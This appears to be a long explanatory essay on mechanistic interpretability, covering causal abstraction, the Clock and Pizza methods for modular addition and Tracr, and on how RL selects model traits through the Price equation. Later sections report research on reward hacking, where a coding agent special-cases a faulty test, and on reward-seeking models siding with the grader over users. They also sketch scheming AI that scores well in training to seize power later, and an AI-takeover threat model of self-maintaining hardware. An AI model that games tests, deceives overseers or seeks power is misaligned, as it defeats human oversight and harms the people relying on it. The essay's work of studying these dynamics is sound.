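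The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* proposes that the training data are the source code and learning is the compiler. It uses this idea to separate two claims that people often confuse: that nobody can write the weights by hand, and that nobody can understand them. The claims are separate, but training data are a poor substitute for source code because they specify only what to do with the examples they contain. A correct compiler has to preserve the procedure in the source code, while two networks trained on the same sums can learn different ways of adding.

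Variables are another weak point in the comparison between networks and programs. Processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep related information together. Olah thought that the functions applied to each neuron similarly encourage a network to give features their own neurons, but he regarded neurons with several unrelated meanings as a serious obstacle. More recent evidence that many neurons are readable makes the difference between neurons and variables look smaller than it did in 2022. Even with readable neurons, someone has to show that a proposed program describes what the network does.

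### When an algorithm describes a network

An algorithm can give the right answers without being the one the network runs, for the reason Quine gave about rules of grammar. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also require the algorithm to match the network's inner workings. To test this, a researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching change inside the network. If the algorithm describes the network, both should then produce the same result.

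To make this exact, a researcher needs a translation τ, which turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a rule ω, which matches changes to the network with changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every change *i* in the chosen set,

τ(result of running the network with change *i*) = result of running the algorithm with change ω(*i*)

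The five-unit "exclusive or" network is small enough to check by hand. Hidden unit A is 1 when only the first input is on, and hidden unit B is 1 when only the second is on. A natural candidate algorithm checks whether only the first input is on, checks whether only the second is on, and returns yes if either check gives yes. With inputs 1 and 1, both hidden units are 0 and so is the output. If a researcher sets A to 1, its value for inputs 1 and 0, the output becomes 1. Changing the result of the algorithm's first check to yes likewise changes its answer to yes. The network and the algorithm also match under the other possible changes to A and B, so the algorithm passes.

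Another algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, and outputs yes if the first is true and the second is false. It gives the right answer for all four input combinations, but it does not describe this network. Both hidden units are 0 when neither input is on and when both are on, so the hidden layer cannot record whether at least one is on. In this case there is a definite fact about which of two equally accurate algorithms the network uses.

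In trained networks, the steps of an algorithm usually don't correspond so neatly to separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is yes for two matching shapes and two matching faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no separate groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they did find a match after rotating the activations. Rotating means describing a layer by weighted combinations of its neurons instead of by the neurons themselves, just as a surveyor can describe a position by its distance to the north-east and north-west instead of to the north and east.

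An algorithm's variables can be distributed over the same neurons and still be changed separately, so distributed representation alone is no reason to deny that a network follows an algorithm.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-known algorithm that researchers have recovered from a trained network does modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with the count starting again at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

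The network learned to treat each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, its method for 8 + 6 would be:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The network represents each point by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two identities: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which is the point at 60 degrees.
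3. Give every possible answer *c* a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. The answer 2 is at 60 degrees, so it gets the highest score, 1. The answers 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8 gets −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would be about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network avoids these near-ties by using five circles, on which adding 1 to the number moves the point 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbours about −2.

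Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A formula made only of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they replaced the scores with the formula's values, the loss on unseen sums, already tiny, fell slightly. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. There would be no reason to expect these interventions to have these effects if the trigonometric description were only a convenient summary of the answers.

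At first the network instead memorised the training sums, getting them all right while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data it became accurate on unseen sums too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Measurements inside the network showed that the trigonometric method built up gradually before the jump in accuracy, which came as training removed the memorised answers. The network thus gave the same answers to the training sums by two different methods at different times, and the change could be detected only by examining its internal workings or testing it on new sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism as it forms.

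### A different method for the same sums

Other networks add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Standard transformers learned the trigonometric method, which the researchers call Clock. Step 2 of that method multiplies activations together, which a transformer's attention mechanism makes possible. When the researchers held the attention constant, which prevented this multiplication, the network learned a method they call Pizza.

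Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, running from 30 to 210 degrees, so the network can find the sum from the line. Doubling either 30 or 210 degrees gives 60 degrees (420 is a full turn plus 60), which is the position of 2.

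The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, which makes its line harder to identify. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, Clock's score for an answer *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Pizza's score is the same, multiplied by the size of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). For four sums with the answer 2, the scores of the right answer are:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock | Pizza |
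|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last case, the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in place, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

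The researchers could also tell the methods apart in the trained networks. For each circle, Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variation in the altered-attention network's scores, and Clock's about 75%. Pizza uses only the average of the two inputs, so a small change to either should affect the scores in the same way. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the result was 99% for the altered network and 33% for a standard one.

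Varying the network's width and attention strength produced sharp switches between the methods. Some networks learned more complicated methods or ran several imperfect copies of Pizza side by side. The task and training data therefore do not determine which algorithm a network learns, even for a problem this simple.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) qualifies this result by showing that Clock and Pizza share a more abstract method. This method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about reconstructing a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons responded to numbers about four apart, which narrowed the answer to a widely spaced set. Other groups used other spacings, and all the groups together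 left only one candidate.

Both descriptions can be right, because the two networks add by the same method at one level of detail and by different methods at a finer level. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example from training methods. Gradient descent is an algorithm, Adam is a particular version of it, and Adam with a particular step size is more specific again. Two engineers may both use gradient descent while running different programs.

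### Programs compiled into weights

For some networks, the program is known in advance. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might read a string of letters and report, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiled network marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. For "x a x b", the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. Each variable in the program is represented by its own directions in the network's activations.

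Engineers can also build such networks by hand. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) constructs networks that do modular addition on fixed-length integers, where the count returns to zero at a power of two. The construction does not require circles or angles.

These cases show that a set of weights can carry out a program in the ordinary sense, with source code and a compiler. Researchers can also use them to test their methods, since a method that cannot recover a known program from compiled weights is unlikely to be reliable on trained ones. Recovering the program is weaker evidence that a method will work on trained weights, because a compiler can keep the variables separate and gradient descent may not.

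Knowing a network's history does not completely settle which program it runs. If training happened to produce exactly the same weights as Tracr, the two networks would respond identically to every input and every intervention, so it would be odd to say that only the compiled one computes the fraction by averaging marks. But if the program a network runs depends only on how the network works now, then how it works now must single out one algorithm, and several results suggest it may not.

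### When too many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers found 85 subnetworks that could do the task alone. For each one, they counted the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found 536 on average, or about 45,500 in total.

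They then started with two candidate algorithms instead and searched the network for places where the algorithms' variables might be. Both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks.

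Some of this variety is harmless, because a network with spare capacity may contain several subnetworks that could each do the job, and it may use all of them at once. The 85 subnetworks therefore need not be 85 rival explanations. It is more troubling that different algorithms passed the same causal test, although the task has only four basic inputs, so an algorithm could easily pass by coincidence. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models to show why it would.

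They also question whether it matters if an explanation is unique. Physicists describe the same motions using either Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations. But knowing whether the network will go wrong on new inputs requires knowing whether the explanations agree about those inputs.

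### The old worry about stones

Hilary Putnam raised a more extreme version of this problem in 1988. He argued that, on a simple view of computation, practically any object runs any program. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, for four steps, and a stone in the sun warms from 10.1 degrees to 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4. If we label the stone's state A at 10.1 and 10.3 and B at 10.2 and 10.4, the stone also goes through A, B, A, B. If this is all it takes to run a program, we learn nothing about a brain or a network by saying that it runs one. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

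David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if each part of the program's state corresponds to a part of the object. The object must also behave as the program specifies under conditions that never arise. A calculator that has just added 2 and 3 would have displayed 9 if someone had entered 4 and 5, but nothing about the stone determines what it would have done with a different input. Causal abstraction includes this requirement because it tests what happens after a change.

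The requirement is still too weak if any translation between network and algorithm is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

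Under these conditions, the translation itself can carry out the algorithm. If each input puts a layer in a different state, the translation can in effect be a table that lists every state with the algorithm's corresponding value. To change a variable, it looks up a state that leads to the required output. The algorithm is then in the table and not in the network, just as *Hamlet* was in the tree-scanning machine and not in the trees.

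This result does not apply to the five-unit network, because its hidden layer does not keep enough information to identify the input. That exception does not extend to language models, since their layers seem to keep nearly all of that information.

The experiments went further than the theorem. In one of the sentences Sutter and colleagues used, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and names the other. With a complex translation, it matched language models perfectly in the intervention test even when the models were untrained, with random weights, and so could not sensibly be said to be working out who had the mango.

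### Which translations to allow

An obvious response is to permit only simple translations, such as rotations. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, the match under simple translations rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the match under the complex translation was almost perfect throughout. Another reason to prefer simple translations is that each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so the network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

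This reason is good but not conclusive, because researchers have found small networks that store sequences in a way no rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues therefore describe a dilemma in which a strict rule may miss algorithms that a network really uses, while a loose one finds algorithms everywhere.

They also found a way to detect the bad translations. A complex translation failed when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in the data used to fit it. It had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for who was giving.

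Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their answer. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contorted translation, but deny that this always explains its behaviour. If a child solves the matching task by comparing each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that fails for arrows has not identified a general ability to compare. They cite work on language models in which variables found with simple translations helped predict behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as when a question about whether a price lies between two numbers switched to another currency.

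This standard favours the Clock and Pizza accounts. By the theorem, someone could probably devise a translation that made a Pizza network appear to run Clock. But on the plain reading, in which two coordinates give a point on a circle, the Pizza account predicts which sums will fail when only one circle is left, and the Clock account does not. This gives a reason beyond taste to choose the Pizza account for that network.

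Comparing networks may sometimes be easier than explaining them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first finding that interpretation, and demonstrates it on small networks and trained language models. The method could help a developer check whether a retrained version of a well-understood model still works in the same way.

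Whether there is a fact about a network's algorithm therefore depends partly on which translations are permitted and how much detail the description should include. Once these are fixed, only some algorithms fit, though there may be more than one. Engineers face a similar choice with ordinary binaries, which they can describe as instructions, as functions or as a payroll system, but the processor's manual and programmers' habits settle most of it in advance.

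### Whether networks are mysterious

Some researchers think talk of unknown algorithms is misguided. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call claims that nobody knows how neural networks work "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They think it makes no sense to apply mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines that engineers designed and built. They argue that experts know a network's structure, what it is for, and the mathematical function that training asks it to approximate. Nobody can fully predict or control a pendulum or a database either, yet experts understand both. In their view, people who sell AI exploit the vagueness of the word "understanding" to make their products seem mysterious.

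Interpretability researchers usually answer that people design the training procedure but not the network it produces. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, and concludes that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task. In Marr's terms, Guest and colleagues are right about the computational and implementation levels, but the interpretability researchers are talking about the algorithmic level.

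Guest and colleagues also argue that someone who understands one artificial neuron understands many, because each does the same simple arithmetic. They are right about the arithmetic, but no single threshold unit can compute "exclusive or", and knowing how such units work does not reveal whether a particular network tests whether only the first input is on or whether at least one is. Finding that out requires examining how the network's units are combined.

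They accept that people do not fully understand the data that a model has stored and compressed. This concession extends to the form in which the data are stored. The network that learned to add modulo 113 trained on the same sums throughout, but stored them first as memorised answers and later as a trigonometric rule. Someone who knew only the sums could not have worked out which form the network was using, or why it suddenly became good at sums it had never seen.

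Research on networks trained to do modular addition also counts against treating neural networks as mysterious, which Guest and colleagues dislike. Engineers built these networks and could read every weight, but nobody knew their method until researchers analysed one. The researchers found it by ordinary means, with some trigonometry and a series of experiments. Nobody has yet produced an explanation this complete for most of what large language models do, but having learned or distributed weights does not make one impossible.

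## Selection without a fixed program

Developers can change what a language model does without knowing which algorithm it follows. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This makes some habits more common and others rarer. If no line of code corresponds to a habit, it may seem impossible to explain why training favoured it.

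Animal breeders measured selection for milk yield long before anyone could identify the genes involved. They needed to know only how much milk each cow gave and how many calves she left. Similarly, a trait of a model can be any feature of its behaviour whose frequency people can measure before and after a training step, such as apologising or editing a test file. Selection is the part of the change in frequency that is due to the trait's correlation with success.

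### The Price equation

George Price found a general way to separate selection from everything else that changes a population. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) uses his equation to study how groups of people come to manage resources. In its usual form, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

- *z* is the trait value of one member of the population. For a trait that is either present or absent, it is 1 or 0.
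- *z̄* is the average of *z*, which for such a trait is its frequency, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average.
- *w* is relative fitness, or how much a member contributes to the next population compared with the average member. Its own average is 1.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of *w* × *z*, minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. This is the selection term. It is positive when members with the trait contribute more than the rest.
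- Δ*z* is the difference between a member's trait value and that of its descendants.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of those differences, counting each member in proportion to its contribution. This is the transmission term. Mutation, for example, belongs here.

Frank (2025) explains in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the equation follows from bookkeeping. If type *i* has a share *qᵢ* of the old population and *qᵢ*′ of the new one, with trait values *zᵢ* and *zᵢ*′, the change in the average is the sum of *qᵢ*′*zᵢ*′ minus the sum of *qᵢzᵢ*. The equation's two terms split this change into the effect of changing the shares while the trait values stay fixed and the effect of changing the trait values at the new shares. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) stresses that the equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the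 causes are and does not reveal them.

### One step of training

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts show some trait and get an average reward of 0.8, while the other 90% average 0.5, so the overall average is 0.53. If each attempt counts towards the next round in proportion to its reward, each group's relative fitness is its average reward divided by 0.53.

| | Share before | Average reward | Relative fitness | Share after |
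|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 10% | 0.8 | 1.51 | 15.1% |
| Without the trait | 90% | 0.5 | 0.94 | 84.9% |

The selection term is 0.151 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because the example assumes that every attempt passes on its trait unchanged. If the rewards stay the same, each step multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.6, so the trait appears in 53.8% of attempts after five steps.

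This calculation requires only frequencies and rewards. The selection term would be the same whether the trait depended on one weight or on all of them. In this sense, people can say what training selects for without finding a program.

But the calculation assumes that reward is fitness, and whether that holds depends on the training method. If the grader adds 1 to every reward, the two averages become 1.8 and 1.5, and reweighting raises the trait only to 11.8%. Many RL methods subtract the average reward first, so for them the added 1 makes no difference. Frank avoids the problem by defining *w* as the change in shares that actually occurs. The equation is then always true, but nobody can work out *w* from the rewards alone.

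### What the transmission term hides

Unlike a cow, a model's attempt has no descendants. Developers discard the attempts after each step and keep only the weights, which then produce new attempts. The transmission term contains any difference between the trait's frequency in the new attempts and the reweighted figure, whatever its cause.

Shared weights can make this difference large. Suppose a single weight, *s*, sets how often a model takes shortcuts in both coding and maths. The frequency is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and *s* is zero, so the model takes shortcuts on half of its attempts in each subject. Attempts with a shortcut earn 0.8 in coding and 0.5 in maths, while the others earn 0.4 in coding and 0.6 in maths.

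Reweighting the maths attempts by their rewards would reduce shortcuts in maths to 45.5%. Gradient descent instead follows the slope of the average reward with respect to *s*, which for a trait with frequency *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in reward. The slope is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for coding and 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.025 for maths, or 0.075 together. With a step size of 4, *s* rises to 0.3, and shortcuts rise to 57.4% in both subjects.

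For maths alone, the selection term is about −4.5 points and the transmission term is about +12. A habit that reduced reward in maths still became more common there because it increased reward in coding. Someone who looked only at the maths attempts would see the large transmission term but not what caused it.

Pooling equal numbers of attempts from the two subjects changes the split, with selection now accounting for 6.5 points of the increase and transmission for only 0.9. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* divides the selection term into selection within groups and selection between them. If the groups here are coding and maths, the 6.5 points are the average of +17.4 in coding and −4.3 in maths, with fitness scaled by the average reward of the whole pool. Selection between the groups contributes nothing, because shortcuts were equally common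 in both. Whether an increase counts as selection therefore depends on which attempts are included in the population, just as whether a memory is local depends on which items one is looking for.

For a small step of gradient descent, a formula that includes the weights predicts the change directly:

change in frequency ≈ *η* × (∇*p* · ∇*J*)

Here *η* is the step size, ∇*p* lists how much a small change in each weight would alter the trait's frequency, and ∇*J* lists how much the same change would alter the reward. The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the products. In the maths example, this gives 4 × 0.25 × 0.075, or 7.5 points, close to the actual 7.4. Every weight in a network can contribute to the sum, so the trait still need not have a location of its own. But predicting the change requires information about the weights that frequencies and rewards do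 not provide.

### From populations to a single network

Frank argues that the Price equation connects natural selection with most learning algorithms. When *w* is plotted against a trait, the selection term equals the slope of the best-fitting line times the variance of the trait. In the one-step example, the slope is 0.566 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so their product is again 0.051. If all attempts have a trait, or none do, the trait has no variance and selection cannot change its frequency.

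The same form holds for a single network. As the variants cluster more closely around their average, the slope across the population becomes the gradient at one point, and a rule for how far to move in each direction replaces the variance. In plain gradient descent, that rule is the step size. Frank adds terms for momentum and noise and obtains methods such as Adam as special cases.

This account describes changes in the parameters, whereas a developer usually wants to know about behaviour. A million weights may shift without changing the frequency of shortcuts. Frank also says that his law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It is useful for showing that selection and gradient descent have a common mathematical form, but it cannot predict which habits a particular training run will produce.

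### Predicting which patterns training favours

The behavioral selection model of Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris is an attempt to make such predictions. It treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns". Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the definition of a pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the actions would change without it. Training selects a pattern if the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to gain influence.

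To use the model, a researcher asks what actions a pattern would lead to, then traces the consequences of those actions through a diagram of the training process. Suppose a coding agent's reward depends on how many tests its code passes, and one test in ten is wrong. Correct code passes nine of the ten tests, while correct code with a special exception for the faulty test passes all ten. Training therefore favours a pattern that leads to the exception, although no developer wanted it.

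Several very different patterns could produce this behaviour. One is reward-seeking, where the AI works out what will score well and does it. Another is scheming, where the AI has a long-term goal and scores well to keep its influence until it can pursue that goal. A third is a patchwork of habits that happens to fit the training tasks. All three could earn the maximum reward in training, but after release a schemer might try to gain power while the patchwork carried on much as before.

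The Price equation cannot separate traits that always occur together, because they have the same covariance with reward. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent still went right. The training rewards could not have revealed this in advance.

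The behavioral selection model therefore also needs a prior, an estimate of which patterns were likely before selection began. The model leaves out some other influences, such as what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, or what many copies might learn from one another after release.

### Reward-seeking under varied training

*Physics of RL* turns part of this model into mathematics. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasoned about how to get reward. If *p* is the probability of reward-seeking, *a* the average reward of reward-seeking attempts and *b* that of the others, the expected reward in one environment (one kind of training task) is

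*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Training can raise all three quantities. At the start, reward-seeking is rare but earns more reward than the model's "local skills", the habits that work only in one environment. While *a* exceeds *b*, training makes reward-seeking more common, but local skills also improve. If they catch up soon enough, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

Training in more environments can change which behavior comes to dominate. Suppose reward-seeking appears in 1% of attempts and earns 0.3 more reward. By the same slope formula as before, one environment raises its log-odds at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. If what the model learns about reward-seeking carries over fully between environments, 100 environments raise its log-odds at a rate of about 0.3, while a local skill is reinforced in only one.

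The model thus has a critical diversity, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over. *Physics of RL* reports that this number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and that the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments, which varied in difficulty and in how much carried over between them, gave a similar pattern.

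These results depend on assuming that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. The equations also contain nothing specific to reward, and one reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over widely too. The model is therefore better evidence about broadly useful patterns than about reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the model's details too seriously and recommends building small language models in which researchers can measure skill, learning speed and transfer directly.

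In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more common. The team verified it in experiments on different models and RL set-ups. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total compute stays the same.

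The practical purpose is to find out which pressure is responsible. In the maths example, a developer who saw shortcuts spreading might penalise them more heavily in maths, where they already lost reward, but changing how the grader scores coding would deal with the cause. Arguments about such causes have so far been mostly verbal, and Van der Weij and colleagues want to replace them with measurements.

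### Tests on o3 and Olmo 3

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test of whether RL produces reward-seekers. They took versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a single RL run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to choose what the grader rewarded.

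The method separates motives that ordinary training does not. A model that has learned to please its grader and one that has learned to help its users may behave identically as long as the grader and users want the same thing. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, explains that the new beliefs come from further training on invented documents. Because every version is trained on the same documents, a difference in the results points to the earlier RL.

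vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers. The effect did not appear. This doesn't show that the result for o3 was wrong, because the two models had different training. If the toy model is roughly right, one should expect reward-seeking to emerge in some runs and not in others, depending on how varied the tasks were and how common such reasoning was at the start. But a theory that can accommodate both results gets little support from either. It would be more convincing if someone measured those quantities first and correctly predicted which models would side with the grader.

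### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Evolution selects among existing variants, whereas gradient descent keeps one network and calculates how to improve it. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, compare this difference to the old dispute between Darwin and Lamarck. In Darwin's account, random variation is enough to supply good candidates, while Lamarck's is closer to a gradient method because an objective directs the changes. They accept both as ways of learning, but think it matters which one a system uses.

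The difference matters most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a language model gives the correct next word a probability of one in a million. In ordinary training on text, the push on that word's score is 1 minus its probability, which is almost the maximum, even though the model never produced the word. In RL, the model has to try a behaviour before the grader can reward it, and a one-in-a-million behaviour has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand attempts.

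Selection among the model's own attempts is therefore a misleading description of training on text, but a fairly good one of RL. Even for RL, it can blur the difference between a model that would earn a high reward and one that training is likely to reach. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may not reach a better network if every network near the current one earns less.

### What counts as a pattern

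The boundaries of a cognitive pattern are usually much harder to identify than those of an organism such as a cow. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes once thinking of circuits, which are groups of connected parts that do a job together, as units of selection that compete inside a network. CarolusRenniusVitellius used to treat the precise definition of a circuit as a detail to settle later, but now considers it the central problem, because the predictions depend on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

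Defining a pattern's influence by what would happen without it does not solve this. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks in an "exclusive or" network that could each do the task alone, so removing one might change nothing. Each would then have no influence by this definition, although together they produce every answer.

Betley defends the vocabulary on practical grounds, arguing that the terms people now use for language models are probably not the best ones and that terms matching what training strengthens or weakens may lead to better predictions. That hope is reasonable, and it doesn't require patterns to have clear boundaries. It does mean that "training selected this pattern" is a hypothesis about the inside of a network. The objection applies to that hypothesis, but not to a measurement such as "this trait rose from 10% to 15.1%."

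### Starting points

A model's behaviour before RL also affects what it learns during RL. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations are exposed to the reward. By "motivations" it means high-level features that shape behaviour, not felt desires. If a model never reasons in a certain way, that way of reasoning has no variance, so its selection term is zero even if it would have earned a high reward.

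Even among patterns that do appear, some may have an advantage from the start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how starting points influence RL, including "rich-get-richer" effects. To see how such effects can arise, suppose a model uses strategy A in 50% of attempts, B in 1% and C in 49%. A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, so the average reward is 0.51.

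Reweighting by reward raises A to 98% and B to 2%. A is still 50 times as common as B because the two strategies are equally good. Suppose instead that each strategy has its own adjustable score and the model learns by gradient descent. The gradient for each score is the strategy's frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245 for A and 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.0049 for B. A's score rises 50 times as fast, so A becomes even more common relative to B, although B is just as good.

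This dynamic protects the model if A is helping the user and B is pleasing the grader, and does the opposite if they are reversed. Developers can therefore influence the outcome by working on the model's habits before RL as well as on the rewards.

### When the hardware is selected too

Everything so far concerns training that people set up and can stop. Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI risk, thinks selection would also act on an advanced AI from outside, and that no software could prevent it. *The convergent dynamic we missed* sets out part of the argument. The argument is about machinery that keeps learning and can maintain itself and make its own replacement parts without people. Current language models do not fit this description. The argument has five main premises.

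1. Physical parts wear out, so such a system must keep producing new ones. It has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that this requires.
2. Any stable configuration in the system counts as code if its effects on the world influence whether it persists. That includes the circuits in a chip and accidental differences between chips, as well as files.
3. These configurations vary, and some have effects that help to maintain or reproduce them. Those become more common, so selection acts on hardware and software together.
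4. A built-in controller can detect, model and correct only a small part of the system's effects, while selection responds to all of them. The controller also removes the harmful variants it can detect, which leaves the undetectable ones to spread.
5. Artificial parts need different conditions from living things. Melting silicon, for example, takes more than 1,400 °C. The system will therefore change its surroundings to suit its parts, until people can no longer survive.

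Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence. It does not require the AI to have a harmful goal, or any goal. Ellen compares it to the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which gets into a rat's brain and makes the smell of cats attractive, so that a cat eats the rat and the parasite can reproduce. The tiny parasite redirects a much more capable animal without understanding it. Ellen adds that the comparison is imperfect, because variants in a machine might help the rest of the machine instead of harming it.

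The second premise uses "code" much more broadly than the criteria for software allow, because it counts a configuration as code even if no one can copy it and no machine reads it as instructions. This broad usage is harmless as a definition. Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on quirks of its own chip, also supports the idea that selection can exploit hardware and settings at once.

A variation can help chips persist without being inherited by the chips that replace them. Suppose 10% of a data centre's chips have an accidental variation that raises their chance of surviving the year from 40% to 80%. Among the survivors, 18.2% have the variation. If a factory then makes the next set of chips from the original design file, and the same accident again affects 10% of them, the share returns to 10%. In the Price equation, the selection term is +8.2 percentage points and the transmission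 term is −8.2.

Ellen would answer that in a self-maintaining system the existing hardware helps to produce the new hardware, so a variation in the old may influence the new. This is possible, but showing that parts vary and wear out is not enough to support the argument. The influence must also occur often enough, and in ways that add up from one round of production to the next.

### Copying, correction and control

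The most direct objection is that digital systems can copy themselves exactly and repair mistakes. A critic replying to Ellen suggested a large population of copies that keep checking one another's entire software and switch off any that have changed. Simple versions of this already work very well. If three copies of a bit each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote gives the wrong answer about three times in a trillion.

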